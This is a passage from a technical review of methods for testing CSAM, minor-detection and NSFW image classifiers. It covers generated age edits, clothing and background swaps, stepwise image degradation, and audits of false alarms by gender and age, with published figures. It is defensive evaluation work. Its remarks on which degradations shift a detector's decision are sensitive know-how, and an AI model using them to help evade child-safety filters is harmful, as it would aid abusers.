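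The mismatched pictures have no correct answer, because nobody has a child's face and an adult's body, but they resemble real images that are hard to classify. Faghel-Soubeyrand, Kloess and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Features for Human Categorisation of Adult and Child Faces*, recount earlier focus groups in which officers who classify abuse images said their task was harder when face and body differed in maturity, or when make-up and clothing made someone look older or younger. For the mismatched pictures, it makes more sense to compare the classifier's score with the spread of ages that human raters guess than with a yes-or-no label.

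### Which parts of a face people use

Faghel-Soubeyrand and colleagues also ran an experiment with people, which provides a comparison for a minor detector. The 16 participants were nine digital forensics analysts from West Midlands Police and seven students or staff at the University of Birmingham. They viewed 12 greyscale photographs of adults' and children's faces, with an oval mask hiding the hair, ears and neck.

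The researchers broke each face into 2,200 small striped patches, each with its own position, orientation and stripe width. On every trial, a computer rebuilt a face from a random selection of its patches, and the participant answered "child" or "adult". The program adjusted the number of patches to keep each person at about 75% correct, which took 276 of the 2,200 on average. After 2,400 trials per person, 38,400 in all, the researchers worked out which patches were associated with correct answers. They left out one participant, who had needed far more patches than the others.

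Patches around the eyes, nose and jawline helped people recognise children, while patches around the nasal bone and eyebrows helped them recognise adults. Very coarse and very fine detail made people more likely to judge a face to be a child's, and intermediate detail made them more likely to judge it an adult's. These results partly agree with an earlier study in which analysts, describing their own work, named large eyes, a small nose, a round face and smooth skin as signs of a child.

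The study used only twelve faces, all of them White with neutral expressions. The researchers suspect that part of the adult signal is a male signal, since the brow ridge grows more prominent in men after puberty. The main results pool the analysts with the other participants, so they don't show whether police experience changes where people look.

Faghel-Soubeyrand and colleagues suggest steering age classifiers towards the regions that people use, arguing that human cues generally remain more reliable when pictures change. The map of these regions is less useful for checking an existing detector. If a detector responded mainly to a collar or a hairline, the mismatch with human judgement would be a good reason to edit that feature next. Agreement would be reassuring but would not prove much, because a network may use a valid cue that people overlook, and it may use the eyes for the wrong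 reason.

### Age edits by generative models

A face swap replaces the face in a picture with someone else's. Generative models, which learn to produce pictures from many examples, can instead make the person already in the picture look older or younger.

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, developed an early version of this approach on a smile classifier. They trained a generator on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. The generator turns a list of 128 numbers, called a latent code, into a small picture of a face, and a second network, the encoder, turns a picture back into a code. For each attribute, such as "young", the team took 800 codes of faces with the attribute and 800 of faces without it. They used most of these codes to fit a flat boundary between the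 two groups, and called the direction perpendicular to that boundary the attribute vector. Adding the "young" vector to a code makes the face look gradually younger, and subtracting it makes the face look older.

With *G* for the generator, *z* for a code and *d* for an attribute vector, their measure is

S = average of [ *f*(*G*(*z* + *d*)) − *f*(*G*(*z*)) ]

This is a paired score change in which the unedited picture *G*(*z*) is the control. Both pictures come from the same generator, so both carry its traces. Subtracting the scores does not remove the effect of anything besides the attribute that the move along *d* adds.

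Edits to age, make-up and other attributes changed the smile classifier's decision on some faces, although the mouths looked nearly identical. Scores changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit, and they changed more for faces whose original score was between 0.3 and 0.7. The share of decisions that flip therefore depends heavily on the starting pictures, so two detectors of minors can be compared only on the same set of pictures.

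The encoder and generator don't reproduce real photographs exactly, so a photograph that has passed through both looks slightly different even when no attribute has been changed. Dash and colleagues therefore compared each edited face with a control edit, a reconstruction that had gone through the same two networks with its attributes unchanged. To test how well the edits blended in, they asked 66 people to pick the edited picture in each of ten such pairs. The average was 5.15 correct, about what guessing would give. The test didn't measure whether a classifier can detect the edits, and a classifier may respond to traces that no person notices.

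Dash and colleagues also edited age. Making faces look older changed the attractiveness classifier's decision to "not attractive" in a net 13.6% of pictures, and making them look younger changed it to "attractive" in a net 8.7%.

These experiments start from an attribute that the tester already suspects. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, used a search to find the attribute instead. Their classifier sorted celebrity faces into young and old with 90.9% accuracy. They locked the age attribute in their editing software and had an optimiser search the 12 other attributes for the smallest change that would switch the classifier's answer from "young" to "old". For all three women whose results they show, the search added eyeglasses. Glasses were much more common among people labelled old in the training pictures, so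 the classifier had apparently learned to use them as a shortcut for age. Three faces only suggest a pattern, but a planned age edit would probably have missed it, because nobody would have thought to vary glasses.

### How many automatic age edits succeed

In *Synthetic Counterfactual Faces*, Ramesh, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built a much larger collection of faces. They used an image generator to make 4,800 faces, divided equally among eight groups (men and women in each of four ethnic categories), and applied 19 edits to each face, such as glasses, a beard, red hair, "old" and "young". This produced 91,200 edited faces.

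Of these, 15,542 (17%) passed automatic checks. One filter removed distorted faces. GPT-4o, a general AI model from OpenAI, checked that the intended feature had appeared and that no unrelated one had. A separate age estimator had to detect a change of at least ten years for age edits and less than ten years for all other edits. Human raters then looked at 751 of the edits that passed and approved 564 (75%). Each edit needed approval from only one rater.

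Making people younger was among the hardest edits. Raters approved 16 of 40 "young" edits, compared with 31 of 40 "old" edits and 39 of 40 face masks. They approved none of the 15 "young" edits they saw of Black men, Black women and Indian men. A tester who trusted the automatic filters would have believed that these edits had changed the person's apparent age, and might have taken an unchanged score as proof that a detector ignores age in those groups.

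Checking age edits with an age estimator is also partly circular. If the estimator and the detector under test both respond to smooth skin, the filter keeps edits that smooth skin and discards subtler ones, which makes the detector look more sensitive to age than it is. Human ratings of age avoid this. A ten-year shift is also not enough for testing a detector of minors, because an edit that makes a 45-year-old look 35 would pass the filter.

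Ramesh and colleagues ran the approved kinds of edit on the image-understanding model inside Instagram's Android app, which scores a picture against hundreds of concepts. Adding sunglasses raised the "sunglass" score by 0.68 for East Asian men and 0.39 for Black women. Adding a face mask lowered the "face" score by 0.09 to 0.22, depending on the group. These results show that outsiders can use edited faces to probe a commercial model and find differences between groups. However, the published table includes no age edits, so it doesn't show how the model responds to apparent age.

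By 2026, general-purpose image editors that follow written instructions had made it practical to change only the face in a real photograph. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 48 photographs of people at work and used Google's Nano Banana Pro to produce ten versions of each, varying the race and gender of the face while keeping clothing, pose, light and background the same. Their checks found the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the edited images. They then asked five AI models that accept images and text questions about the pictures. When the pictures otherwise matched, the models tended to pick the man as the higher earner and the woman as the safer person to approach.

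Chen and colleagues told the editor to keep the person's approximate age, so their pictures can't show how age affects a classifier. The same design could easily be used to test this by varying only age. Two of their precautions are worth copying. They repeated part of the study with other editing software and found similar patterns, which makes it unlikely that traces left by one program produced the results. They also checked whether a mismatch between an edited face and an unedited body had distorted the results, a problem that is more severe when the face is a ten-year-old's.

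### When an age edit changes something else

Generative edits rarely change one feature alone. Features that appeared together in the training pictures stay partly linked in the model, which researchers call entanglement. When Denton and colleagues added heavy make-up to a face, the hair often changed style or colour, and sometimes a beard appeared or vanished. Their "young" vector often changed hair colour or baldness as well.

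An age edit may also change a person's hair or add glasses, and whether this is a problem depends on what the tester wants to know. Denton and colleagues considered the hair changes appropriate, since grey hair is part of looking old. Dash and colleagues based their edit on a causal diagram in which age affects grey hair, a receding hairline and eyeglasses, so making a face older may add all three. Ramesh and colleagues tried to hold everything except age constant. Edits that include these accompanying changes measure the total effect of looking older, while edits that exclude them measure the effect of the face's age alone. If a classifier used the glasses shortcut that Liu and colleagues found, a total-effect edit would make it appear to respond strongly to age when it was partly responding to glasses. For a classifier that detects minors, face shape and skin texture are plausibly part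 of apparent age, while make-up and hairstyle only tend to accompany it. A careful tester would report results from both kinds of edit.

Newer editing software still makes unrequested changes. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, gave six text-guided editors instructions about hair, accessories and head position, and evaluated about a million pictures. On average, the editors made 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions. Requests for a new hairstyle, for instance, often changed the hair colour too. Nair and colleagues didn't test age edits, but they found more unrequested changes on old faces than on young ones. The size of that gap is uncertain because one of their two photograph collections had only 41 pictures of older people, showing eight individuals. If the gap is real, a control made from a different, younger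 person's picture would contain fewer unrequested changes and so subtract too little.

Human ratings can reveal entanglement if the tester asks about each feature separately. Denton and colleagues proposed showing people the two pictures, asking how much another attribute, such as hair, had changed, and averaging the answers over many pairs. Nair and colleagues arranged machine-detected changes in a grid, with a row for each requested edit and a column for each change that occurred. In their example of why this matters, the hair changed colour although the edit didn't call for it, but an AI model rating the overall quality of the edit still gave the picture 0.8 out of 1.

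Raters also overlook features. In the study by Ramesh and colleagues, this caused 43 pictures to fail a first round of ratings and then pass a second. Several raters per pair are a sensible minimum.

Once the ratings show which other features changed along with apparent age, a control edit can measure how much those features contributed to the change in the classifier's score. For example, if making adults look younger also darkens their hair, the tester makes another version of each original in which only the hair darkens, then subtracts that version's score, instead of the original's, from the younger-looking version's score. Dropping the pairs with visible hair changes takes less work but is less reliable, because the remaining faces may be the ones that the software barely altered.

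Skin texture is the hardest case because editing software tends to smooth skin, and smooth skin is one of the signs analysts use to recognise a child. An adult-to-adult swap can therefore make the adult look slightly younger, so part of the 0.06 in the worked example might be a response to age. Asking raters to guess the ages of the original and the control separately would show whether the swap changed apparent age. If the control looks three years younger than the original, the editing term includes an age effect, and D understates the influence of age.

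### No published test on a CSAM classifier

No published study appears to have applied face swaps or generated age edits to a CSAM classifier. The results above come from classifiers of smiling, attractiveness and age in celebrities, from a general model in a photo app, and from large AI models that answer questions about pictures. They show that the method can find hidden influences on a score. No one has publicly measured how much any CSAM classifier depends on faces, or on the right parts of them.

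The experiment is feasible for systems with a separate age model, such as the one Gutfeter and colleagues designed. It might also work with Thorn's apparent-maturity label if customers receive that label for ordinary pictures, but the result would apply only to that label.

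## Experiments that change skin exposure, background and image quality

Experiments on bare skin, backgrounds and image quality mostly check that the classifier's score does not change, unlike the age edits in the previous section, which were expected to change it. The measure is again the paired score change between an edit and its control.

| Edit | Sound classifier | Sign of a shortcut | What else may change by accident |
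|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday clothes to a swimsuit (adults only) | A nudity score may rise; age, sexual-activity and CSAM scores stay the same | The CSAM score climbs with the amount of skin | Body shape, pose, apparent age |
| Office to bedroom, same clothed person | No score changes | The CSAM score rises, perhaps even for an empty bedroom | Lighting, cut-out edges, the person's size relative to the furniture |
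| More blur, compression or shrinking, or altered colour | Slight damage has no effect; heavy damage makes the age estimate less certain | The CSAM score of harmless pictures rises as quality falls | Blur removes signs of age; recolouring changes skin tone |

### Why only adults' clothing changes

Even changing a child's coat to a swimsuit would require software to invent parts of the child's body, so a careful tester does not edit children's clothing. This means the tester cannot use edits to find out whether a classifier gives bare skin more weight when the person is a child. Testing the classifier on ordinary unedited photographs, such as those of babies in nappies, can partly fill that gap.

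With adults, the best method is to photograph a consenting person twice in the same place and light, once in everyday clothes and once in a swimsuit, which requires no editing software. If the tester has only one photograph, it is better to add a bathrobe to a swimsuit photograph than to remove one, because the software doesn't have to generate what is underneath. As a control for the bathrobe, the tester can add an item that covers almost no skin, such as a wristband, or change the swimsuit's colour.

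A swimsuit can also be a cue apart from the skin it exposes. Running shorts and a vest can show about as much skin, so if the score rises for the swimsuit but not for the running clothes, the classifier is probably reacting to swimwear.

### From counting skin pixels to the exposure ratio

Early nudity detectors labelled each pixel as skin or not skin and calculated the proportion of skin pixels in the picture. According to Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, this failed because the labelling depended on lighting and was unreliable across different skin colours, and because a fixed cut-off for "too much skin" misclassified people in bikinis, especially people with larger bodies.

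Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, use a measure that looks only at the person. Software divides the person into regions, and with *B*, *F*, *C* and *H* for the areas of body skin, face skin, clothing and hair,

exposure ratio = *B* / (*B* + *F* + *C* + *H*)

Face skin counts as part of the person but not as exposed skin, because otherwise every portrait would get a high value. Two invented photographs of a million pixels each illustrate this. In a passport-style portrait, the face covers 400,000 pixels, the neck 10,000, hair 100,000 and clothing 190,000. In a beach photograph, a distant swimmer has 33,000 pixels of body skin, 2,000 of face, 12,000 of swimsuit and 3,000 of hair.

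| | Skin as a share of the whole picture | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Passport-style portrait | 41% | 0.01 |
| Distant swimmer | 3.5% | 0.66 |

The old method treats the portrait as far more revealing. The exposure ratio puts them in the right order, although neither picture is sexual.

Abdel Magid and colleagues used the ratio to study reward models, which score computer-generated pictures for quality. When they adjusted pictures to get higher scores from a reward model called PickScore, the people in them ended up wearing less. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. PickScore was trained on people's choices between pictures, and it apparently learned a preference for bare skin that isn't part of its stated purpose. A child-safety classifier could learn a similar bias from its training data.

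Testers can also use the ratio to check the edit. It should rise between the bathrobe and the swimsuit and stay level in the control. But the ratio may look fine even if the software has also slimmed the body or changed the pose, so human raters still need to compare the pictures.

### Bare skin without sexual content

Abdel Magid and colleagues stress that the ratio is not a moral judgement about skin. A swimmer at a race has a high ratio, as does a patient whose back a dermatologist is photographing. Adults engaged in sexual activity can have a low ratio if they are almost fully dressed. The Polish hotline's pictures included both kinds of mismatch between skin exposure and sexual content.

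The best-measured example comes from art. Riccio and colleagues ran three public nudity filters on three sets of images: 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had removed, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit.

| Filter | Removed artworks flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
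| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Riccio and colleagues assume that every flagged artwork is an error. That is a little strict for filters designed to find nudity, and artworks that platforms had already removed are probably harder to classify than average. Even so, NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 detect almost the same share of the pornography, while OpenNSFW2 flags more than four times as many of the WikiArt nudes. Filters that detect similar shares of pornography can therefore differ widely in how they treat nudity alone. Private Detector flags the least art and would rank first if only false alarms were measured, but it also misses more than a quarter of the pornography, so its low figures come from a general tendency to flag less nudity.

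Likewise, if a classifier's CSAM score doesn't change when an adult's clothing is edited to a swimsuit, that is a good sign only if the classifier also detects CSAM well, which an outside tester cannot check.

### Swapping the background

To test for a background shortcut, the tester cuts a clothed adult out of an office photograph and pastes the figure into several bedrooms, bathrooms and beaches, keeping its size and position the same. The control is the same figure pasted into other offices, which also introduces cut-out edges and a new background but keeps the type of scene the same. The tester then runs the classifier on each background with nobody in it. If empty bedrooms score higher than empty offices, the room is a cue by itself. If the empty rooms score the same but the figure scores higher in bedrooms than in offices, the classifier is responding to the combination of person and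 room.

Photographing an empty room is safer than erasing a person from a picture of one. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) avoided using a neural network to fill the gap left by a removed object because it might put back what usually belongs there, such as an insect on a flower. In a bedroom, it might add a person or a teddy bear. A simple patch also leaves information about the missing object. A model trained only on objects against a black background still classified 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, compared with 11% by chance, probably because the size of the patch was a clue.

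Xiao and colleagues ran the standard version of this experiment on general image classifiers. They pasted objects from nine classes of everyday pictures, such as dogs, fish and vehicles, onto backgrounds from the same class or from a randomly chosen class. ResNet-50, a widely used network, correctly classified 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of those with a same-class background and 76.3% of those with a random one. Of the total drop of 19.9 percentage points, 13.9 came from cutting, pasting and changing to a different background of the same type, and 6.0 came from the type of background. Without the same-class control, a tester would have attributed the whole drop to the type of background.

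The 6.0-point gap was the smallest among the models Xiao and colleagues tested. Gaps ranged from 6 to 14 points for models trained on the full ImageNet collection and from 13 to 22 for models trained on the nine classes alone. They also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. Averages can therefore hide a few backgrounds with a very strong effect, and a tester who uses a single bedroom background may pick one of them or miss them all.

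Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured changes in a score, which is closer to what a tester of a child-safety classifier would do. They pasted 5,794 birds onto land and water backgrounds and tested the resulting 23,176 pictures on three models that classify pictures by comparing them with text descriptions. For each bird, they recorded how strongly the model preferred "waterbird" or "landbird" and how much that preference changed with the background. Switching between land and water changed the preference 1.67 times as much as switching to another background of the same type in OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 times as much in a CLIP model trained on other data, and 1.39 times as much in SigLIP, a related model from Google.

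Replacing one lake with another still moved CLIP's score about 60% as far as replacing the lake with a forest, and SigLIP's about 72% as far. For SigLIP, the ratio of the forest shift to the lake shift fell below the study's threshold of 1.5. Sahoo and colleagues warn that pasting artefacts and differences between individual scenes limit any causal conclusion. A child-safety test should therefore use many bedrooms and many offices, because one pair of rooms will differ in much more than their type.

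Testers also need to decide which pairs to discard. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare pictures with and without a cue such as a background. They sensibly drop pairs in which the edit failed, left obvious artefacts or changed other content. They also drop pairs in which removing the cue didn't lower the model's score by a minimum amount, because they want to trace a known effect through a network. A tester who copied this last rule would find an effect in any classifier, because the rule removes every pair that shows no effect.

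### Where newer models stand

Classifiers have become much more accurate since 2020, but their dependence on backgrounds has fallen less. The table shows accuracy on the nine-class test. The newer results come from *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) and *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a paper on training image encoders with captions.

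| Model | Same-class background | Random-class background | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, as tested in 2020 | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2, smaller version | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 |
| iFAM, which masks the background | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2.4 |
| Simple classifier on frozen CLIP-style embeddings | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 |

The last row is the most relevant to child safety, because several systems described earlier train a small classifier on embeddings from general networks. *LeVLJEPA* tested three such encoders and found gaps of 11 to 12 points. These encoders were trained on far fewer pictures than leading commercial ones, so the gap in a deployed product might be smaller. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also identifies backgrounds as a particular source of error in encoders of this kind. It proposes extra training on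 synthetic pictures as a remedy, which came close to its best results with as few as 50 cut-out objects.

iFAM, the system that Aniraj and colleagues built, has the smallest gap. One network looks at the whole picture and selects the regions that matter, and a second network sees only those regions. Blanking the background before the second network starts is important, since ordinary networks mix information from the whole picture in their later layers. Wang and Lu found the same problem from another direction. Replacing a network's internal values at the cue's location undid the cue's influence in early layers but not in late ones.

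A child-safety classifier built like iFAM would be hard to mislead by changing the background. However, it would also ignore the context that investigators use in ambiguous cases. Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that context is useful when objects are blurry or distorted.

A classifier may depend heavily on some backgrounds even when the average gap is small. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested versions of CLIP on 33,000 pictures with varied backgrounds and found that the loss of accuracy depended mostly on the class. For some classes, most versions relied heavily on the background, while for others it barely affected any version. A result for beaches may therefore reveal little about bathrooms, so the tester should report each type of scene separately. No published study appears to have done this with a CSAM classifier.

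### Clothing and background together

Testing one feature at a time can miss a shortcut that depends on two features together. In this invented example, each consenting adult is shown in everyday clothes and in a swimsuit, and the tester pastes both versions into office and bedroom backgrounds. The numbers are average CSAM scores.

| | Office | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyday clothes** | 0.03 | 0.05 |
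| **Swimsuit** | 0.06 | 0.31 |

A tester who changed only the background, using people in everyday clothes, would find a rise of 0.02. One who changed only the clothes, in offices, would find 0.03. Both would probably conclude that the classifier was fine. If the effects simply added up, the swimsuit in the bedroom would score 0.08, but it scores 0.31. The difference is the interaction:

I = (0.31 − 0.05) − (0.06 − 0.03) = 0.23

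The swimsuit adds 0.26 to the score in the bedroom and only 0.03 in the office. The choice of scale matters here too, because two features that multiply the odds independently would produce a score above the 0.08 expected from adding their effects. On the log-odds scale, the expected score without an interaction is about 0.10, still far below the observed 0.31, so the interaction is present on both scales. To test whether it could be chance, the tester calculates I for each adult and applies the sign-flip test from the previous section.

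Everyone in these pictures is an adult, so the high score is a mistake whatever caused it. The classifier may have learned to associate bare skin in a bedroom with abuse images, or the bedroom may change what the swimsuit looks like, since a bikini next to a bed resembles underwear. Repeating the test with running kit would help to separate these explanations. A beach is a useful third background because swimsuits are normal there, and a low score would show that the classifier accepts bare skin where people expect it.

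### Lowering image quality in steps

To test the effect of image quality, the tester makes several copies of an ordinary picture with increasing amounts of one kind of damage, scores each copy with the classifier and plots the score against the amount of damage. Blur, compression, lower resolution and faded colour each need their own series. The control is the original picture, saved again by the same software with no damage added. Unlike the clothing edits, this test can include pictures of clothed children.

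With a minor detector, the tester plots one curve for clothed adults and another for clothed children. Both should be flat at first, then move towards each other as the evidence of age disappears. If both curves rise together, the detector is treating poor image quality as a sign of youth. The CSAM score should stay near zero in both series. A steady rise would suggest the classifier has learned to associate poor-quality photographs with seized material.

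The score may jump at one step simply because a face detector stops finding the face, and a system like the one by Ernesto and colleagues then fills in zeros for the age features. Many classifiers shrink each picture to a small fixed size first, so halving the size of a large photograph may leave the score almost unchanged. That result gives little evidence about whether the model can cope with missing detail.

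*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tests newer models that accept both pictures and text. It describes them as fairly robust to many common forms of image damage, probably because their training pictures contain plenty of it. Noise, blur and snow affected them more.

Testers should be careful about what they publish. Reporting that a detector is sensitive to blur helps developers and buyers, but publishing the exact blur level at which its decision changes would mainly help offenders, so testers should give that figure only to the vendor.

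### The under-18 detection benchmark

*Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASWIFT-20k, a set of 20,560 face photographs from public collections, to test how well models detect minors in poor-quality pictures. The set includes 2,914 faces turned or tilted by more than 45 degrees, 4,280 with strong expressions, 5,430 with low sharpness and 5,430 with low contrast, and smaller groups with low brightness or unusual colour. Some pictures belong to several groups.

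Their detector uses a frozen face encoder and a small trained network, which estimates age and also decides separately whether the person is under 12, 15, 18 and 21. Missing a child is worse than raising a false alarm, so the team set the under-18 threshold to catch 99% of minors on a cleaner set of 39,000 pictures. To reach that level, a plain age estimator had to flag everyone it judged to be under 32.

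They report precision *P*, the share of flagged people who really are minors, and recall *R*, the share of minors flagged. The F2 score combines the two and gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 / (1/*P* + 4/*R*)

On ASWIFT-20k, F2 rose from 0.742 for the plain age estimator to 0.833 for the best version of the new detector. Recall stayed close to 0.99, but precision was only 0.51, so about half of the people the detector flagged were adults. Precision was 0.56 on the cleaner pictures, so the harder pictures lowered it only slightly.

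The results for individual kinds of picture vary much more. These groups come from both test sets combined:

| Pictures | Under-18 precision | Average error in estimated age |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.49 | 4.4 years |
| Blurry | 0.31 | 4.7 years |
| Low contrast | 0.28 | 4.7 years |
| Low colour saturation | 0.21 | 4.4 years |
| Head turned far to one side | 0.92 | 2.9 years |

The groups contain different people, so comparing them can't reliably show that faded colour makes the detector much worse or that turning the head improves it. In ASWIFT-20k, 2,521 of the 2,914 pictures with extreme head angles come from a collection of children's faces, and precision rises with the share of children even if the detector behaves the same way. For example, a detector that catches 99% of minors and wrongly flags 10% of adults has a precision of 0.52 if 10% of the people are minors and 0.98 if 80% are.

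The age errors support this reading. For faded pictures the average error is 4.4 years, slightly below the 4.5 years for ASWIFT-20k as a whole, so the low precision is probably due in large part to a shortage of minors in that group. Blur and low contrast may themselves reduce accuracy, since the age error is slightly higher for those pictures. Gaul and colleagues advise caution because the groups are so uneven.

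Fading or blurring copies of the same photographs would settle the matter, because the mix of ages would be identical at every step. Gaul and colleagues used a similar design in another test, where each face appears once normally and once with a black bar over the eyes. The average age error was 4.11 years for the two versions combined. Without separate figures for each version, the effect of the bar is unknown.

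## Audits of ordinary, unedited photographs

In an audit, the tester runs a classifier on thousands of harmless, unedited photographs and compares how often it wrongly flags different groups of them. An audit can use far more photographs than anyone could edit and check by hand, and none carry traces of editing software. But the groups differ in many ways at once, so an audit is better at finding a problem than at identifying its cause.

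Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, audited three NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers, which look for sexual content in general and not for CSAM. Developers had used these models, or close relatives of them, to clean training data or to block generated pictures:

- NSFW-CNN is a single network that sorts pictures into five categories, one of them pornography.
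- CLIP-classifier is a small network on top of embeddings from OpenAI's CLIP. Its developers trained it on about 242,000 pictures.
- CLIP-distance has no training of its own. It compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of 17 undisclosed concepts and flags the picture if any of them is close enough.

The results are for an older classifier, CLIP-distance, which is the safety checker of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found that Stable Diffusion's checker matched human judgement on only 59.0% of 400 generated pictures, while a tool called Moderation API matched it on 89.2%.

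### False alarms by gender

Leu and colleagues used 11,106 web photographs of people from Google's Conceptual Captions (GCC), 11,628 from COCO and, as a control, 11,685 pictures without people. They treated every picture as safe, so every flag counts as a false alarm. The percentages here are calculated from their counts because two of the printed rates for NSFW-CNN don't match the counts beside them.

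| Model | No people | COCO | GCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 10 (0.09%) | 49 (0.42%) | 68 (0.61%) |
| CLIP-classifier | 1 (0.01%) | 249 (2.14%) | 834 (7.51%) |
| CLIP-distance | 131 (1.12%) | 144 (1.24%) | 520 (4.68%) |

CLIP-classifier almost never flags pictures without people. CLIP-distance flags them nearly as often as it flags COCO's pictures of people, so some of its errors must come from objects.

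The gap between women and men is much larger for CLIP-classifier than for the other two models:

| Model | GCC women | GCC men | COCO women | COCO men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.23% |

In GCC, CLIP-classifier flagged women 28 times as often as men. In COCO it flagged them about six times as often, and nearly all of the difference between the datasets comes from the pictures of women. Because the model is the same, the two datasets must show women differently. GCC's pictures came from the web and were selected less strictly, and Leu and colleagues suspect that more of them resemble NSFW content. Even so, most of the flagged women were doing something ordinary, such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. Many of the few flagged men had features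 that people associate with femininity.

All three models also flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. That finding is weaker, because the collections held about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. NSFW-CNN's rate for darker skin in GCC, 0.095%, comes from a single flagged picture.

Errors like these can distort other research. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) studied pictures on CivitAI, a site for sharing generated images, and found that 85.44% of those showing women were rated above the mildest level, compared with 73.66% of those showing men. Some of the ratings came from automatic classifiers, and the study cites Leu and colleagues as a reason for caution. The same doubt applies to *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), which compares detection rates on generated pictures by gender and race. A higher rate for women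 could mean that the generator produces more images of them undressed, that the detector is biased, or both.

### False alarms by age

Only GCC had age labels, and only 745 of its pictures showed children. The counts in brackets follow from the published rates.

| Age group (pictures) | NSFW-CNN | CLIP-classifier | CLIP-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, 0–14 (745) | 1.074% (8) | 1.208% (9) | 9.128% (68) |
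| Young, 15–29 (2,535) | 0.907% (23) | 12.308% (312) | 6.785% (172) |
| Adult, 30–64 (2,980) | 0.369% (11) | 3.523% (105) | 3.993% (119) |
| Senior, 65 or over (223) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 5.830% (13) |

The paper's text and table conflict. According to the text, NSFW-CNN and CLIP-classifier flagged children most often, and CLIP-distance flagged the young group most often. In the table, NSFW-CNN and CLIP-distance flagged children most often, while CLIP-classifier flagged children about a tenth as often as the young group and a third as often as adults. The table is more reliable because its rates correspond to whole numbers of pictures.

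In the table, only CLIP-distance gives solid evidence of a higher rate for children than for adults. The gap between 9.1% and 4.0% is far too large to be due to chance. NSFW-CNN's rate for children is based on eight pictures, and chance could easily explain why it is slightly higher than the rate for the young group.

The age bands are also poorly suited to child safety because they group 15- to 17-year-olds with 29-year-olds, so the table can't give a rate for everyone under 18.

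### Age and bare skin vary together

Many of the pictures of children that the models flagged showed babies who were undressed or wearing only a nappy. Adults rarely appear like that in everyday photographs. A classifier that reacts to bare skin would therefore flag more children than adults even if it ignored age.

An invented example shows how well this could explain the figures for CLIP-distance. Suppose a filter ignores age completely, flags 30% of pictures with a lot of bare skin and flags 1% of all others. If 28% of the child pictures and 10% of the adult pictures show a lot of skin, the false-alarm rates are:

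- children: 0.28 × 30% + 0.72 × 1% = 9.1%
- adults: 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 1% = 3.9%

These are almost exactly the real rates. A filter that reacted to young faces and ignored skin could also produce them, so the audit can't distinguish such a filter from one that responds to skin.

The face swaps and bathrobe photographs described earlier can help separate the effects of age and exposure. A higher sexual-content score would suggest an effect of age if it appeared when a clothed adult was given a child's face, and an effect of exposure if it appeared when an adult wore a swimsuit instead of a bathrobe. To test the combination of childhood and bare skin, the tester has to sort unedited pictures, for example using the exposure ratio from Abdel Magid and colleagues to compare children and adults who show similar amounts of skin. With 745 child pictures to start from, some of the matched groups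 would be very small.

*‘There Is No Standard’* (The Guardian, 2023) describes an experiment that changed one thing at a time without editing software. Microsoft's moderation tool rated photographs of co-author Gianluca Mauro for "raciness". He scored below 22% bare-chested in long trousers, 97% wearing a bra, and 99% with the bra held next to him. The bra explains the jump, at least for this one man and this version of the tool, because his sex stayed the same and wearing the bra covered some of his skin.

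### Marking the regions that matter

Error rates show which pictures a model gets wrong, and a heatmap can suggest which part of the picture caused the error. Leu and colleagues used two methods to make heatmaps.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that needs access to the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids, and each grid *A*ₖ shows where in the picture some pattern occurs. The software calculates how much the class score would rise if the values in a grid rose slightly, and averages this over the grid to get a weight *w*ₖ. It then adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values:

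heatmap = max(0, Σ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ)

The result, stretched over the photograph, is a blurry patch of colour that can separate a face from a table but not an eyelid from an eyebrow.

*RISE* (2018) introduced an alternative that needs only the model's scores. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes it, the software makes a small grid, switches off cells at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and shifts it slightly. It then multiplies the photograph by the resulting mask, which blacks out some regions. The software scores thousands of these masked copies, and a pixel's importance is the average score of the copies in which it stayed visible.

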